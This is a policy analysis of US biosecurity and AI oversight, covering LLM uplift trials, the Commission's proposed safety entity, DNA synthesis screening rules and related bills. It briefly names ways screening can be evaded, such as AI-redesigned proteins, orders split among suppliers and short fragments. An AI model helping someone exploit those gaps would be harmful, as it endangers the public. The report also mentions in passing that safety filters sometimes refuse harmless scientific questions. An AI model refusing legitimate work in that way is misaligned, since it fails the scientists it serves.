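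The pattern was similar for data and computing. The organizations wanted access to be restricted for new datasets that could raise the risk of a pandemic, but the Commission's definition of sensitive data leaves out such datasets. They also wanted access to government supercomputers to depend on the "Five Safes," a checklist covering a user's project, identity, setting, data and outputs. The access controls planned for the Web of Biological Data partly meet these requests, but the commissioners attach no comparable condition to the supercomputers at the proposed Centers for Biotechnology.

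The organizations also disagreed with the staff about the purpose of oversight. They accepted that the government should know how the United States compares with its rivals, but said the first purpose of its AIxBio rules should be to protect the public, and that it should not base them mainly on that comparison. They supported the intelligence assessments, but said these would not reduce risk unless somebody acted on them.

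One of the Commission's omissions, publication standards for harmful code, matters less than it might seem. The organizations agreed that such standards would be useful, but they warned that relying heavily on them would be "a failed strategy." By the time scientists submit a paper, they have already shared the dangerous material with colleagues, often without any security. Journals also don't want to decide whether such material should be published. The organizations wanted the government to review risky algorithms before anyone funded or began the work. There is some precedent in biology, where the government has special rules for high-risk experiments, and the White House released a new policy on them in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. The Commission did not propose early review for algorithms either, though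 it would be the better safeguard.

The Commission met some of the organizations' smaller requests. They wanted more green cards for scientists, and the Commission recommended new ones for biotechnology experts. They also wanted international cooperation to extend beyond the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, and the Commission's principles allow for work even with China. But the Commission did not take up their proposal to train more people to test AI models for biological threats.

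Overall, the organizations got most of the controls they wanted on physical DNA and almost none of those they wanted on AI models. One of them, the Federation of American Scientists, supports the report and its recommendations in its *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025), mainly for their benefits to innovation, competitiveness and the economy. This endorsement is not evidence that the federation had changed its mind about mandatory tests, because an organization can support a large package without thinking that every part is sufficient.

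### Do LLMs add anything to the internet?

When the staff wrote that LLMs did not significantly raise the risk, the few available experiments supported that conclusion. In the RAND study they cited, small teams playing attackers had seven weeks to write plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had an LLM. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

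OpenAI published its own trial the same month, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants with access to GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers than those who had only the internet, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Either difference could have been chance. Both trials were too small to rule out a modest effect, and the models they tested are long out of date.

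By the spring of 2025, there was evidence against the claim that LLMs offered nothing beyond the internet. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and their collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Good answers do not guarantee a successful experiment, but the test covered the sort of practical knowledge that the staff had thought a chatbot could not provide.

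A trial by Anthropic supported the same conclusion. As an exercise, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored an average of 25%, while those who also used Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. The groups were very small, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, a difference that large is hard to reconcile with the staff's 2024 finding.

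Developers acted on such results before any law required them to. In May 2025, a month after the Commission's final report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that it had never used before. They included tighter security to prevent theft of the model and filters to block dangerous requests about weapons. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections, though it had not established that it did. In July, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and added safeguards, also as a precaution.

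These decisions are better evidence that the old reassurance no longer held than that a chatbot could enable an attack, and they prove neither. A company may gain some publicity from announcing that its model is powerful enough to need special protection. But filters also cost money and sometimes annoy legitimate scientists by refusing harmless questions, so developers have reasons not to add them needlessly. The decisions are also voluntary, and a developer under commercial pressure could reverse them.

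### Does laboratory skill still protect us?

The staff's second reason has held up better. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory, where 153 novices attempted a series of tasks relevant to work with viruses. Some had LLMs and others had only the internet. About 5% of the LLM group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

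The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from moderately less likely to more than twice as likely. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. But the trial does show that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in a few weeks.

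That result is reassuring about those models but much less so about today's, which are far more capable and can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hands-on skill probably remains a serious barrier, because a model can't hold a pipette or notice contamination in a sample it isn't shown. But automated laboratories could lower this barrier, and the Commission wants many more scientists to use them. This is a strong argument for the user checks that the biosecurity organizations requested.

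### Design tools and the experts who use them

Events since 2024 have largely supported the staff's concern about experts with biological design tools. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, published in March 2025, the National Academies found that such tools could already help design individual molecules, including harmful ones. They also found that no available tool could design an entirely new virus, and that a shortage of suitable data was one of the main obstacles. They recommended that the government keep watching for developments, such as important new datasets, that would change this assessment.

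One such development came within six months, when scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. They based the designs on a well-studied natural virus, and the new viruses can't infect people. Designing a virus that spreads between humans would be far harder. Still, AI had gone from designing parts of a virus to designing a whole one much sooner than many readers of the National Academies' report would have expected.

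The staff had also warned that experts might use design tools to get around gene synthesis screening. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that some screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The team worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to function. The exercise took place on computers, so it did not show that the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. The independent group of 2024 might have done this kind of work routinely, finding weaknesses, reporting them to people who could fix them, and measuring the improvement.

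The sharp division between the two types of tool is the premise that has held up worst. The staff wrote that a chatbot able to run design tools for a novice was "still far from a reality," though they knew of one company that had already built a chatbot interface for its own employees. National laboratories now plan to have AI agents manage whole investigations. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* (2025) describes relevant capabilities as coming from both general frontier models and models trained on biological data.

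The Commission's hopes also undermine the division. In 2024 its staff expected a breakthrough that would make biotechnology research faster and more accessible to "industry experts." The commissioners' "ChatGPT moment" would apparently extend that access to everyone. If that happens, the tools will no longer be too difficult for amateurs, and one of the two empty boxes in the staff's risk table will need an entry.

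The three questions about tool, skill and intent are still worth asking, as long as assessors treat the answers as temporary. They would need to test LLMs and design tools together, with people of different abilities, and repeat the tests when a much stronger model appears. The staff's 2024 call for a dynamic approach was sound. The commissioners want the proposed safety body to evaluate threats continually, but they don't require it to measure how much AI models help.

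## The proposed federal body for biosafety and biosecurity

In recommendation 4.4a, the Commission suggests that Congress bring the government's scattered rules on dangerous biology together under a single new entity in the Department of Commerce, with $1.04 billion over five years. The Commission presents this entity only as "one solution" in *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, the part of its final report on safety, so Congress could follow the recommendation without creating the entity.

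### What the Commission thinks is wrong

The Commission's first complaint is that when research advances faster than the rules, scientists and officials tend to call for a moratorium, which stops the work while they decide what to do. Researchers did this in the early days of genetic engineering, then spent years designing safety rules with the government. The Commission also mentions the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments, and says innovators lose time, money and public trust when work stops unexpectedly. But the United States still led the genetic engineering industry for decades after the pause.

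The other main tool is a list of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, health and agriculture officials control who may possess, use or transfer anything on it. A list works well when scientists already know how dangerous an organism is, but badly for new or poorly understood dangers, and biologists can now design sequences too new to be listed.

The Commission also complains that too many offices share the work. Several agencies inspect the same laboratories and ask the same questions on different schedules. Responsibility for gene synthesis is split among the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FBI and the White House. Many of these agencies see safety as peripheral to their main mission and have little incentive to work on it. This is the most persuasive part of the diagnosis, because it helps explain the delays the Commission describes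 next.

The government took 13 years to update its 2010 guidance on gene synthesis screening. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), companies turned that guidance into their own standards and updated them in 2017, six years before the government revised its version. The government also took ten years to modernize its oversight of experiments that could produce knowledge useful for causing harm or make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

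Parts of the diagnosis are overstated. The Commission calls the screening standards voluntary as of February 2025, but the White House had made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research in April 2024, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS. The standards were voluntary only for everyone else. The Commission also describes "20 years of trying and failing" to prevent harm without stifling innovation. Yet it acknowledges that the government doesn't routinely evaluate its tools and so can't tell how much safety they provide or how much innovation they prevent. Without those measurements, the Commission can't show that the rules have failed, though it can show that they are slow and confusing.

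The commissioners considered keeping each agency in charge of its own measures, as HHS and the Department of Homeland Security had proposed in December 2024, but rejected this because it would leave the work divided.

### The five tasks

The new entity would both make rules and develop better ways to meet them.

| Task | Main duties | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Find risks | Test equipment and "advanced tools" in laboratories; collect reports from scientists and whistleblowers | Perhaps among the tools |
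| Fund safety research | Support ambitious projects; try out new methods with companies and scientists | Machine learning to judge unfamiliar sequences and organisms |
| Spread good practice | Standardize practices across funding agencies; train safety staff | Not mentioned |
| Consolidate and enforce rules | Oversee the Select Agent Program; enforce gene synthesis screening; license high-containment laboratories | Advice to other agencies on cybersecurity for biological algorithms and data |
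| Work abroad | Improve international standards; share information on preventing misuse | Not mentioned |

For the first task, the entity would set up a no-fault reporting system, so that scientists could describe a near miss or a worrying result without fear of punishment. This could uncover problems that inspectors never see. But the entity would also license laboratories and accredit their safety staff, and scientists may hesitate to report problems to an office that can close their laboratory. Partly for this reason, American pilots send similar reports to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. Congress could likewise assign the reports to a separate office.

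The research funding would be modeled on that of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, whose managers back risky projects that might solve a hard problem quickly. One possible project is a better way for safety officers to handle experiments that don't fit any existing policy. They must now either stretch a rule written for something else or let the work go ahead unreviewed. Another possible project is safety "by design," in which scientists build protection into an organism or a machine from the start.

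The fourth task would bring the most change. The entity would immediately start modernizing the Select Agent Program and enforcing screening, and would update other policies over time. It would also create a comprehensive licensing system for laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two highest, where scientists handle the most dangerous pathogens. Licensing could cover private laboratories that receive no federal grants and so can't be penalized by losing them. The Commission doesn't say which existing offices would close or transfer their staff, and without such transfers the new entity could become an additional inspector for laboratories.

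In these tasks, AI is mainly a tool for the entity to use. Where biotechnology overlaps with another technology, the entity would help other agencies adapt their own policies. Under this wording, it could require a company to screen a DNA order, but could not require an AI developer to test a model or keep it off the internet.

Concentrating on DNA makes some sense, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. However, it relies heavily on one checkpoint. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could test the models while the new entity dealt with the sequences they produce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology* proposes at least $8 million a year for the center to develop standards for AI in biology. NTI also endorses the Commission's entity, so it evidently thinks the country needs both.

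### A DNA order that matches nothing

Suppose a scientist uses a biological design tool to invent a protein, then orders the 600-letter gene for it. The sequence is not on any list and does not resemble anything in GenBank, the public archive of genetic sequences. It might encode a useful enzyme or a new toxin.

Under the rules in force when the Commission wrote its report, the company would compare the order with known sequences, 200 letters at a time. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a stretch counted as a "sequence of concern" if its best match came from a pathogen or toxin on a federal control list, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. The invented gene has no such match, so it would pass.

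HHS anticipated this problem in its guidance (2023), which recommends, but does not require, that companies use ways to identify sequences that match nothing in GenBank. The Center for Health Security notes that the White House also planned to ask companies, from October 2026, to try to screen for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. That would catch a known danger missing from the lists but do much less about a gene whose effects nobody knows. A careful company might question the customer or refuse the order, but a less careful one could ship it. A privately funded customer could also choose a supplier that didn't screen at all.

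Under the Commission's plan, the company could first run the sequence through a machine learning model, funded by the entity, that estimates how dangerous the gene's product might be. If the result was worrying or unclear, the company could report it to the entity, whose specialists could examine the design and perhaps test the product in a secure laboratory. They could then update the screening procedures to guide companies that receive similar orders.

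The commissioners describe the parts of this process but not how they would work together. They don't say whether the company would have to hold the order while it waited, how soon the entity would have to answer, or who would pay for the delay. They also don't say that every supplier would have to screen orders, although enforcement would achieve little otherwise.

False alarms would be a serious difficulty. If companies received 100,000 orders a year for unfamiliar sequences, only one of them dangerous, and the model wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, staff would have to review about 1,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one. They could manage that with quick checks on the customers, but not with laboratory tests. The number of unfamiliar orders will also grow as AI gets better at designing proteins.

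A buyer could also divide a dangerous sequence among several suppliers, so that no company sees enough of it to be suspicious. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a shared system that would look for patterns across companies and use cryptography to keep their customer data private. The Commission doesn't mention split orders, but a central body would be a natural choice to run such a system.

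### Commerce as the home

The Commission gives three reasons for choosing the Commerce Department: its culture of promoting innovation, its experience with measurement and standards, and its focus on security. The second is the best reason because the department includes NIST, which already has a program on synthetic DNA, described in NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Screening requires someone to define what a good screening program should catch, build a fair test and compare the results, which is the kind of work NIST does.

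Closeness to industry would also be useful, because companies know their own machines and customers better than officials do. Makers of synthetic DNA have asked for enforceable rules. In June 2026 their leaders signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). (FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, helped organize the letter.)

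The obvious objection is that the Commerce Department would both promote and regulate biotechnology. Under the Commission's funding table, it would receive $1.065 billion for the Independence Investment Fund and almost the same amount for the safety entity. If a startup in the fund's portfolio had a dangerous accident, the secretary of commerce would be responsible for both the investment and the investigation. Having an outside manager run the fund would reduce the conflict, but the secretary would still want the fund to succeed.

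Congress faced this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency. The biotechnology industry is more varied and has many more companies, so no single firm would have as much influence. But an office inside a department that is judged by growth will still find it hard to tell a promising company to stop.

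*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, among the challenges for screening policy in general. In this industry, capture might lead to strict rules rather than weak ones. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the Washington think tank AEI, points out that companies meeting American standards would gain an advantage over those that didn't. Established companies might therefore support requirements that a small newcomer couldn't afford, even if some didn't make people safer.

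The present arrangement also has a conflict, because HHS both funds a large share of American biomedical research and writes rules for it. Moving enforcement to Commerce would separate the regulator from the main funder, but Commerce has little experience with the laboratories it would have to license. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and an Agriculture Department agency now jointly run the Select Agent Program, and they employ people who understand outbreaks in humans and animals. Commerce would need to take on many of those people or learn the work while doing it.

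### The case for an independent agency

The Commission cites earlier proposals for a separate agency in an endnote but doesn't explain why it preferred Commerce. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz set out one design in *Establishing a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency for the United States* (2024). The Scowcroft Institute, one of the four organizations that had responded to the staff's AI proposals, offered another in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025).

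Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz and the Scowcroft Institute would both place the work in an independent agency. Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz name theirs for the two traditional fields, biosafety and biosecurity. The Scowcroft Institute's term, "bioresponsibility," is broader and closer to the Commission's "safe, secure, and responsible." The institute also presents its agency as a way to safeguard American leadership in the life sciences, so favoring an independent agency over Commerce need not mean putting safety ahead of competitiveness.

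The Commission complains that safety suffers because agencies treat it as a side job. An independent agency would address that complaint better than the Commerce Department would, because safety would be its only responsibility. Its director could order a laboratory to close without harming another part of the same organization. The public might also find its reassurances more believable after an accident.

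But a new independent agency would start without NIST's laboratories or a cabinet secretary to defend its budget. That budget would be easy to cut when money is tight, because the agency would be small and would mostly deliver bad news. Independence still wouldn't rule out regulatory capture, since the agency would have to hire from the companies and universities it oversees.

These considerations favor dividing the work. NIST could write the standards and test the screening software, and an independent agency could license laboratories and punish violations. This would consolidate less than the Commission proposes, but two bodies with clear duties would still be simpler than the current system. AEI prefers writing responsible companies' existing practices into law to creating a new framework. That would probably be quicker for screening, but it wouldn't help with duplicate inspections or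 with an experiment that fits no existing rule.

### How much weight safety gets

Only one of the Commission's 49 recommendations covers safety, but safety seems to matter more to its program than that count suggests. The recommendation, 4.4a, is one of the 18 that Congress "must" carry out. One of the report's four principles also includes biosafety and biosecurity standards, though only as a subject for cooperation with other countries.

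The money tells a similar story. In its funding table, NSCEB gives the recommendation $1.04 billion of the $15.142 billion total.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all recommendations | 2% |
| Share of all funding | 6.9% |
| Share of funding for the 18 "musts" | 16% |
| Rank by funding, out of 49 | 4th |

The Commission asks for $1.04 billion, whereas 16 of its 49 recommendations have no funding at all, including the one on ethical principles for military biotechnology. NTI suggests that the government spend at least 1% to 2% of its biotechnology investment on biosafety and biosecurity, which would come to $150 million to $300 million of the Commission's budget. The Commission's request is more than three times the upper figure. This comparison is slightly generous to the Commission, because the $1.04 billion would also have to pay for licensing, inspections and enforcement, and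 the funding table doesn't divide the sum among the five tasks.

Safety is therefore a secondary but serious priority for the commissioners. They would spend almost five times as much on making biology easier to engineer as on safety, and they present safety partly as a way to give innovators confidence. But the proposed entity, if fully funded, would be a major new regulator. The larger risk for safety is that Congress passes the popular parts of the program and leaves out the entity.

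### The screening rules in late 2026

One month after the Commission published its final report, President Trump issued an executive order called "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research." He suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, until officials had written a new policy. He also told them to revise or replace the 2024 screening rules.

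EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists, quotes the order's aim as screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable." The president wanted an approach that "effectively encourages" suppliers to screen, which is softer than the Commission's "enforcing." But the order also included penalties. According to Weathers, it held whole institutions responsible for violations by their grant recipients and employees, and it called for legislative proposals to cover research that receives no federal money.

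The White House released a policy on high-risk research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya described three principles behind it: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole research enterprise must monitor risks, and scientists, institutions and funders will be accountable. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that scientists' reviews were mixed, and that even some who favor tighter regulation feared vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government will support. The Commission hoped its proposed entity would resolve this sort of uncertainty.

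According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House issued the new screening rules on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. They will not take full effect until October 2027. During the delay, the old framework's future was uncertain, and companies had to decide how much to invest in meeting requirements that might soon change.

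Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

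This is a considerable improvement on the 2024 rules, under which suppliers mostly certified their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards and test the screening systems by trying to fool them. New benchtop synthesis machines must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use.

The policy achieves part of what the Commission wanted without creating the new entity. It defines duties more clearly than before but still divides them among several agencies. NIST, which is part of the department the Commission preferred, has the central technical role. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, HHS will maintain the list of approved suppliers with the Agriculture Department, and the FBI will be among the authorities that receive reports of suspicious orders.

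*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarizes what three American specialists told *Science* about the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it, but warned that a bioterrorist could buy many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules don't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it.

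Gronvall also worried that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins is more hopeful about its effect abroad, since foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty. That could work for large exporters, but it would do little about a supplier that sells only in its own country or a buyer who looks for the least careful supplier. No screening rule would stop someone from altering DNA by methods that don't require ordering synthetic DNA, which is one reason Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

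Funding is the most immediate weakness. NIST has a great deal to do in less than a year, but the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding," and Endy said it was unclear whether the funding would arrive. If NIST can't test screening software on time, suppliers may have no approved software to use, and officials may have to delay the rules or accept weaker checks. The Commission's $1.04 billion was meant to prevent this kind of mismatch between duties and resources.

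The other large gap is privately funded work. The White House says it wants the policy to encourage screening of all orders, but it cannot enforce this, and a future president could revise the policy. Bipartisan bills in both chambers would go further. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. Under that law, Commerce would write the rules and NIST would test the screeners, including against sequences designed by AI.

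The inventor of the 600-letter gene would therefore face a stricter check from October 2027, but only if the laboratory receives federal money. The supplier would have to verify the customer and run the sequence through approved software. Whether the software flagged the gene would depend on the list and algorithm that NIST maintains. Weathers urged the government to define dangerous sequences by what they do as well as by the organisms they come from, and to use AI to recognize harmful functions in unfamiliar designs. If NIST does this successfully, the supplier could hold the order for review. If NIST relies mainly on resemblance to known threats, the gene would probably pass again.

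## Which recommendations became law

By August 2026, 25 of the Commission's 49 recommendations had become law "either in full or in part," according to its September newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). That count is generous. Of the 18 recommendations that Congress "must" carry out, only two have become law in roughly the form the Commission wanted, and two more have in part. Three of those four are from the defense chapter. A Senate bill that has not passed partly matches the safety recommendation, 4.4a.

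### From a recommendation to a law

On April 9, 2025, the day after the final report came out, the Commission's four members in Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, according to National Law Review. The Commission needed outside sponsors for most of its other proposals. It reported 312 meetings on Capitol Hill in 2025, and in 2026 it began publishing draft bills for proposals that nobody had introduced. Some legislators took up its ideas on their own. Representative Chrissy Houlahan proposed biotechnology training for the military "as a reflection of the findings" of the Commission, her spokesperson told DefenseScoop.

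A standalone bill goes to the committee responsible for its subject, and most bills never leave committee. The NDAA is a better vehicle because Congress passes one every year. The Commission had already used it before the final report. NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) describes measures in that law that came from the Commission's May 2024 proposals. The annual intelligence authorization bill has served as a second vehicle.

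The armed services committees write the first draft of the NDAA, and they can easily add a Pentagon office, a war game or a purchasing rule. Other committees have jurisdiction over new programs at the Commerce Department or the National Science Foundation. Legislators can still add such programs to the NDAA, but the leaders of those committees usually have to agree. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that adopted four of the biotechnology provisions in July 2025, told Breaking Defense that much of the remaining work fell under other committees' jurisdiction.

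### The defense law for 2026

The House passed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 by 312 to 112 on December 10, 2025, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The Senate then passed it by 77 to 20, according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *CPA Applauds U.S. Senate’s Final Passage of the ‘National Defense Authorization Act’*. President Trump signed the bill on December 18.

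Giordano counts 17 new biotechnology provisions in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress created a Biotechnology Management Office that reports to the deputy secretary of defense, a small military counterpart to the national coordination office that the Commission wants in the White House. Section 246, listed in AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, requires a Pentagon biotechnology strategy. Other provisions cover ethical guidelines and building biomanufacturing plants. *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025) also mentions requirements for storing biological data from Pentagon-funded work so that AI can analyze it.

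An NDAA authorizes programs, but the money comes from separate appropriations laws. The armed services committees added a modest $34 million in the House and $25 million in the Senate for biotechnology research and data. According to BioCentury's *Defense bill’s China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025), the law would probably do little to restrict Chinese firms or bring Pentagon-funded research to market.

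### The BIOSECURE Act

The ban on certain Chinese suppliers is section 851 of the same law, according to Gruenspecht, Beck and Cox (2026), in *New Biotech Nat'l Security Controls May Have Blunted Impact*. Most people still call it the BIOSECURE Act, after the earlier bills. The Commission endorsed one of those bills in May 2024, and the House passed it that September, seven months before the Commission's final report. The Commission therefore helped a campaign that was already well under way, and little of the credit for the ban belongs to the final report.

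Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025) explains that the ban keeps federal agencies, their contractors, and recipients of federal grants and loans from buying or using equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern." These include companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, others that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) designates, and related firms that meet the same security criteria. Unlike earlier versions, the final law does not name particular companies.

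The law's process for OMB designations is in one respect fairer than the Commission's proposal to let the president add companies, because a company that OMB designates receives a notice with the criteria and has 90 days to object. Companies on the Pentagon's list get no such notice, and the June 2026 version of that list includes Chinese biotechnology firms.

The ban will start slowly:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
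|---|---|---|
| OMB publishes its first list | One year after enactment | December 2026 |
| OMB issues guidance | 180 days after the list | June 2027 |
| Officials revise the federal purchasing rules | One year after the guidance | June 2028 |
| The ban takes effect | 60 to 90 days after the revision | August or September 2028 |

If every step takes as long as the law allows, the ban will begin after April 2028, the end of the three years the Commission gave the country to act. Contracts signed before the ban takes effect are also exempt from some of its provisions for five years. The delay weakens the ban as an emergency measure but makes it much safer for patients, because drug makers need years to move production.

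### The unfinished bill for 2027

Both armed services committees added more biotechnology provisions to their bills for fiscal year 2027. According to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026), the House committee approved research prizes, a trial of manufacturing near the front, and a cloud laboratory program with at least one laboratory for biotechnology. It also approved a trial of monitoring systems at military bases, including one that can detect pathogens without knowing in advance what to look for. Such monitoring would help fill a gap in the Commission's plan for deterrence.

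The Senate committee went further on AI. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) describes section 1654, which would require the Pentagon to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models. The Pentagon could not buy a model that was inconsistent with the framework. The section comes closer to the tests biosecurity organizations requested in 2024 than anything in the Commission's 49 recommendations. It would cover only the models the Pentagon buys, although developers that want military contracts might apply the same standard to their other products.

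The House passed its bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier. House Republicans also arranged to attach a voter identification bill that lacked the votes to pass the Senate. The Senate's version is S. 4784, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The leaders of both armed services committees were still receiving appeals about the bill on October 6, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The bill also contains biotechnology provisions that few people oppose, and these are held up by a dispute that has nothing to do with biotechnology.

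Legislators also tried to add non-defense proposals to the House bill. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists 13 amendments that match its recommendations. Bice and Khanna, the two House commissioners, submitted six of them. Submitting an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote on it, so the list doesn't show which proposals the House accepted.

### Coordination and biological data

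The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (H.R. 2756 in the House, S. 1387 in the Senate) would create the national coordination office. It has moved slowly, even though all four congressional commissioners support it. The Senate health committee held hearings on March 19, 2026, according to The Lobby's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025*. Bice then submitted the House bill as one of the 13 amendments. House appropriators also asked the White House science office to report on what such an initiative would need, according to NSCEB's *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process*.

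The data bills came later, all of them in 2026:

| Bill | Number | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Biological Data Act | H.R. 9307, S. 4770 | Create the single point of entry to biological data |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | H.R. 7907, S. 4069 | Set standards for data used in AI models |
| America's Living Library Act | H.R. 7832, S. 4023 | Sequence organisms on public lands |
| SCALE Biology Act | H.R. 8981 | Start a NIST program on biological measurement |

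Young and Padilla are among the sponsors of the Web of Biological Data Act, introduced in both chambers on June 11. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs have endorsed all four bills, according to NSCEB (2026). Both companies develop biological AI and would benefit from better public data, so their support, though sincere, also serves their own interests.

The Congressional Research Service noted that another bill, the American Genetic Privacy Act (H.R. 2286), could meet part of recommendation 4.2 by prohibiting the disclosure of certain genetic information to China. In September 2026, Young, Bice and Khanna helped introduce bills to protect biotechnology facilities and data as critical infrastructure, according to Bergeson & Campbell.

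### The safety bill

The bill closest to recommendation 4.4a is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar. NSCEB (2026) writes in its June newsletter that the bill "reflects components" of the recommendation and would modernize the government's biosecurity framework. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs support the bill.

S. 3741 probably did not originate with the Commission. Neither Cotton nor Klobuchar is a commissioner, and the Commission says only that the bill resembles its own work. The press releases listed on its home page announce the Web of Biological Data Act and several workforce bills, but not S. 3741. The Commission did contribute to the earlier discussion with two papers on gene synthesis security in 2024. But biosecurity organizations were also calling for mandatory screening that spring, so the shared ideas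 don't show who influenced whom.

House appropriators have taken a smaller step in the report on their bill for the Commerce Department. They provide up to $6 million for NIST to develop and test standards for gene synthesis screening. They also ask the department to explain which gaps in its legal authority prevent universal screening, and to suggest ways to enforce it. The money would help NIST carry out the White House's new screening rules, but it is only about 3% of what the Commission wanted to spend on safety in an average year. Agencies usually follow committee reports, but the reports are not statutes, so the Commission overstates their force when it says such language gains the weight of law once a bill leaves committee.

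### The 18 "musts"

The scorecard below counts a recommendation as partly enacted only if Congress has passed a substantial part of it. The Pentagon's new biotechnology office, for example, does not count as progress toward a national office. The Commission, by contrast, counts any provision that reflects part of a recommendation.

| Recommendation | Status | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain Chinese suppliers (2.5b) | Enacted | NDAA for 2026, section 851 |
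| Ethical principles for military use (3.1a) | Enacted | NDAA for 2026 |
| Biomanufacturing plants for defense | Partly enacted | NDAA for 2026, with funding left to appropriators |
| Outbound investment rules (3.3a) | Partly enacted | December 2025 law, followed by a new rule |
| National coordination office (1.1a) | Introduced | H.R. 2756, S. 1387 |
| Simpler regulation (2.1a) | Introduced | H.R. 2756, S. 1387 |
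| Independence Investment Fund (2.2a) | Introduced | H.R. 6412 |
| Plants for testing production at scale (2.3a) | Introduced | H.R. 7936, H.R. 8918 |
| Critical infrastructure protection (2.4a) | Introduced | Bills of September 2026 |
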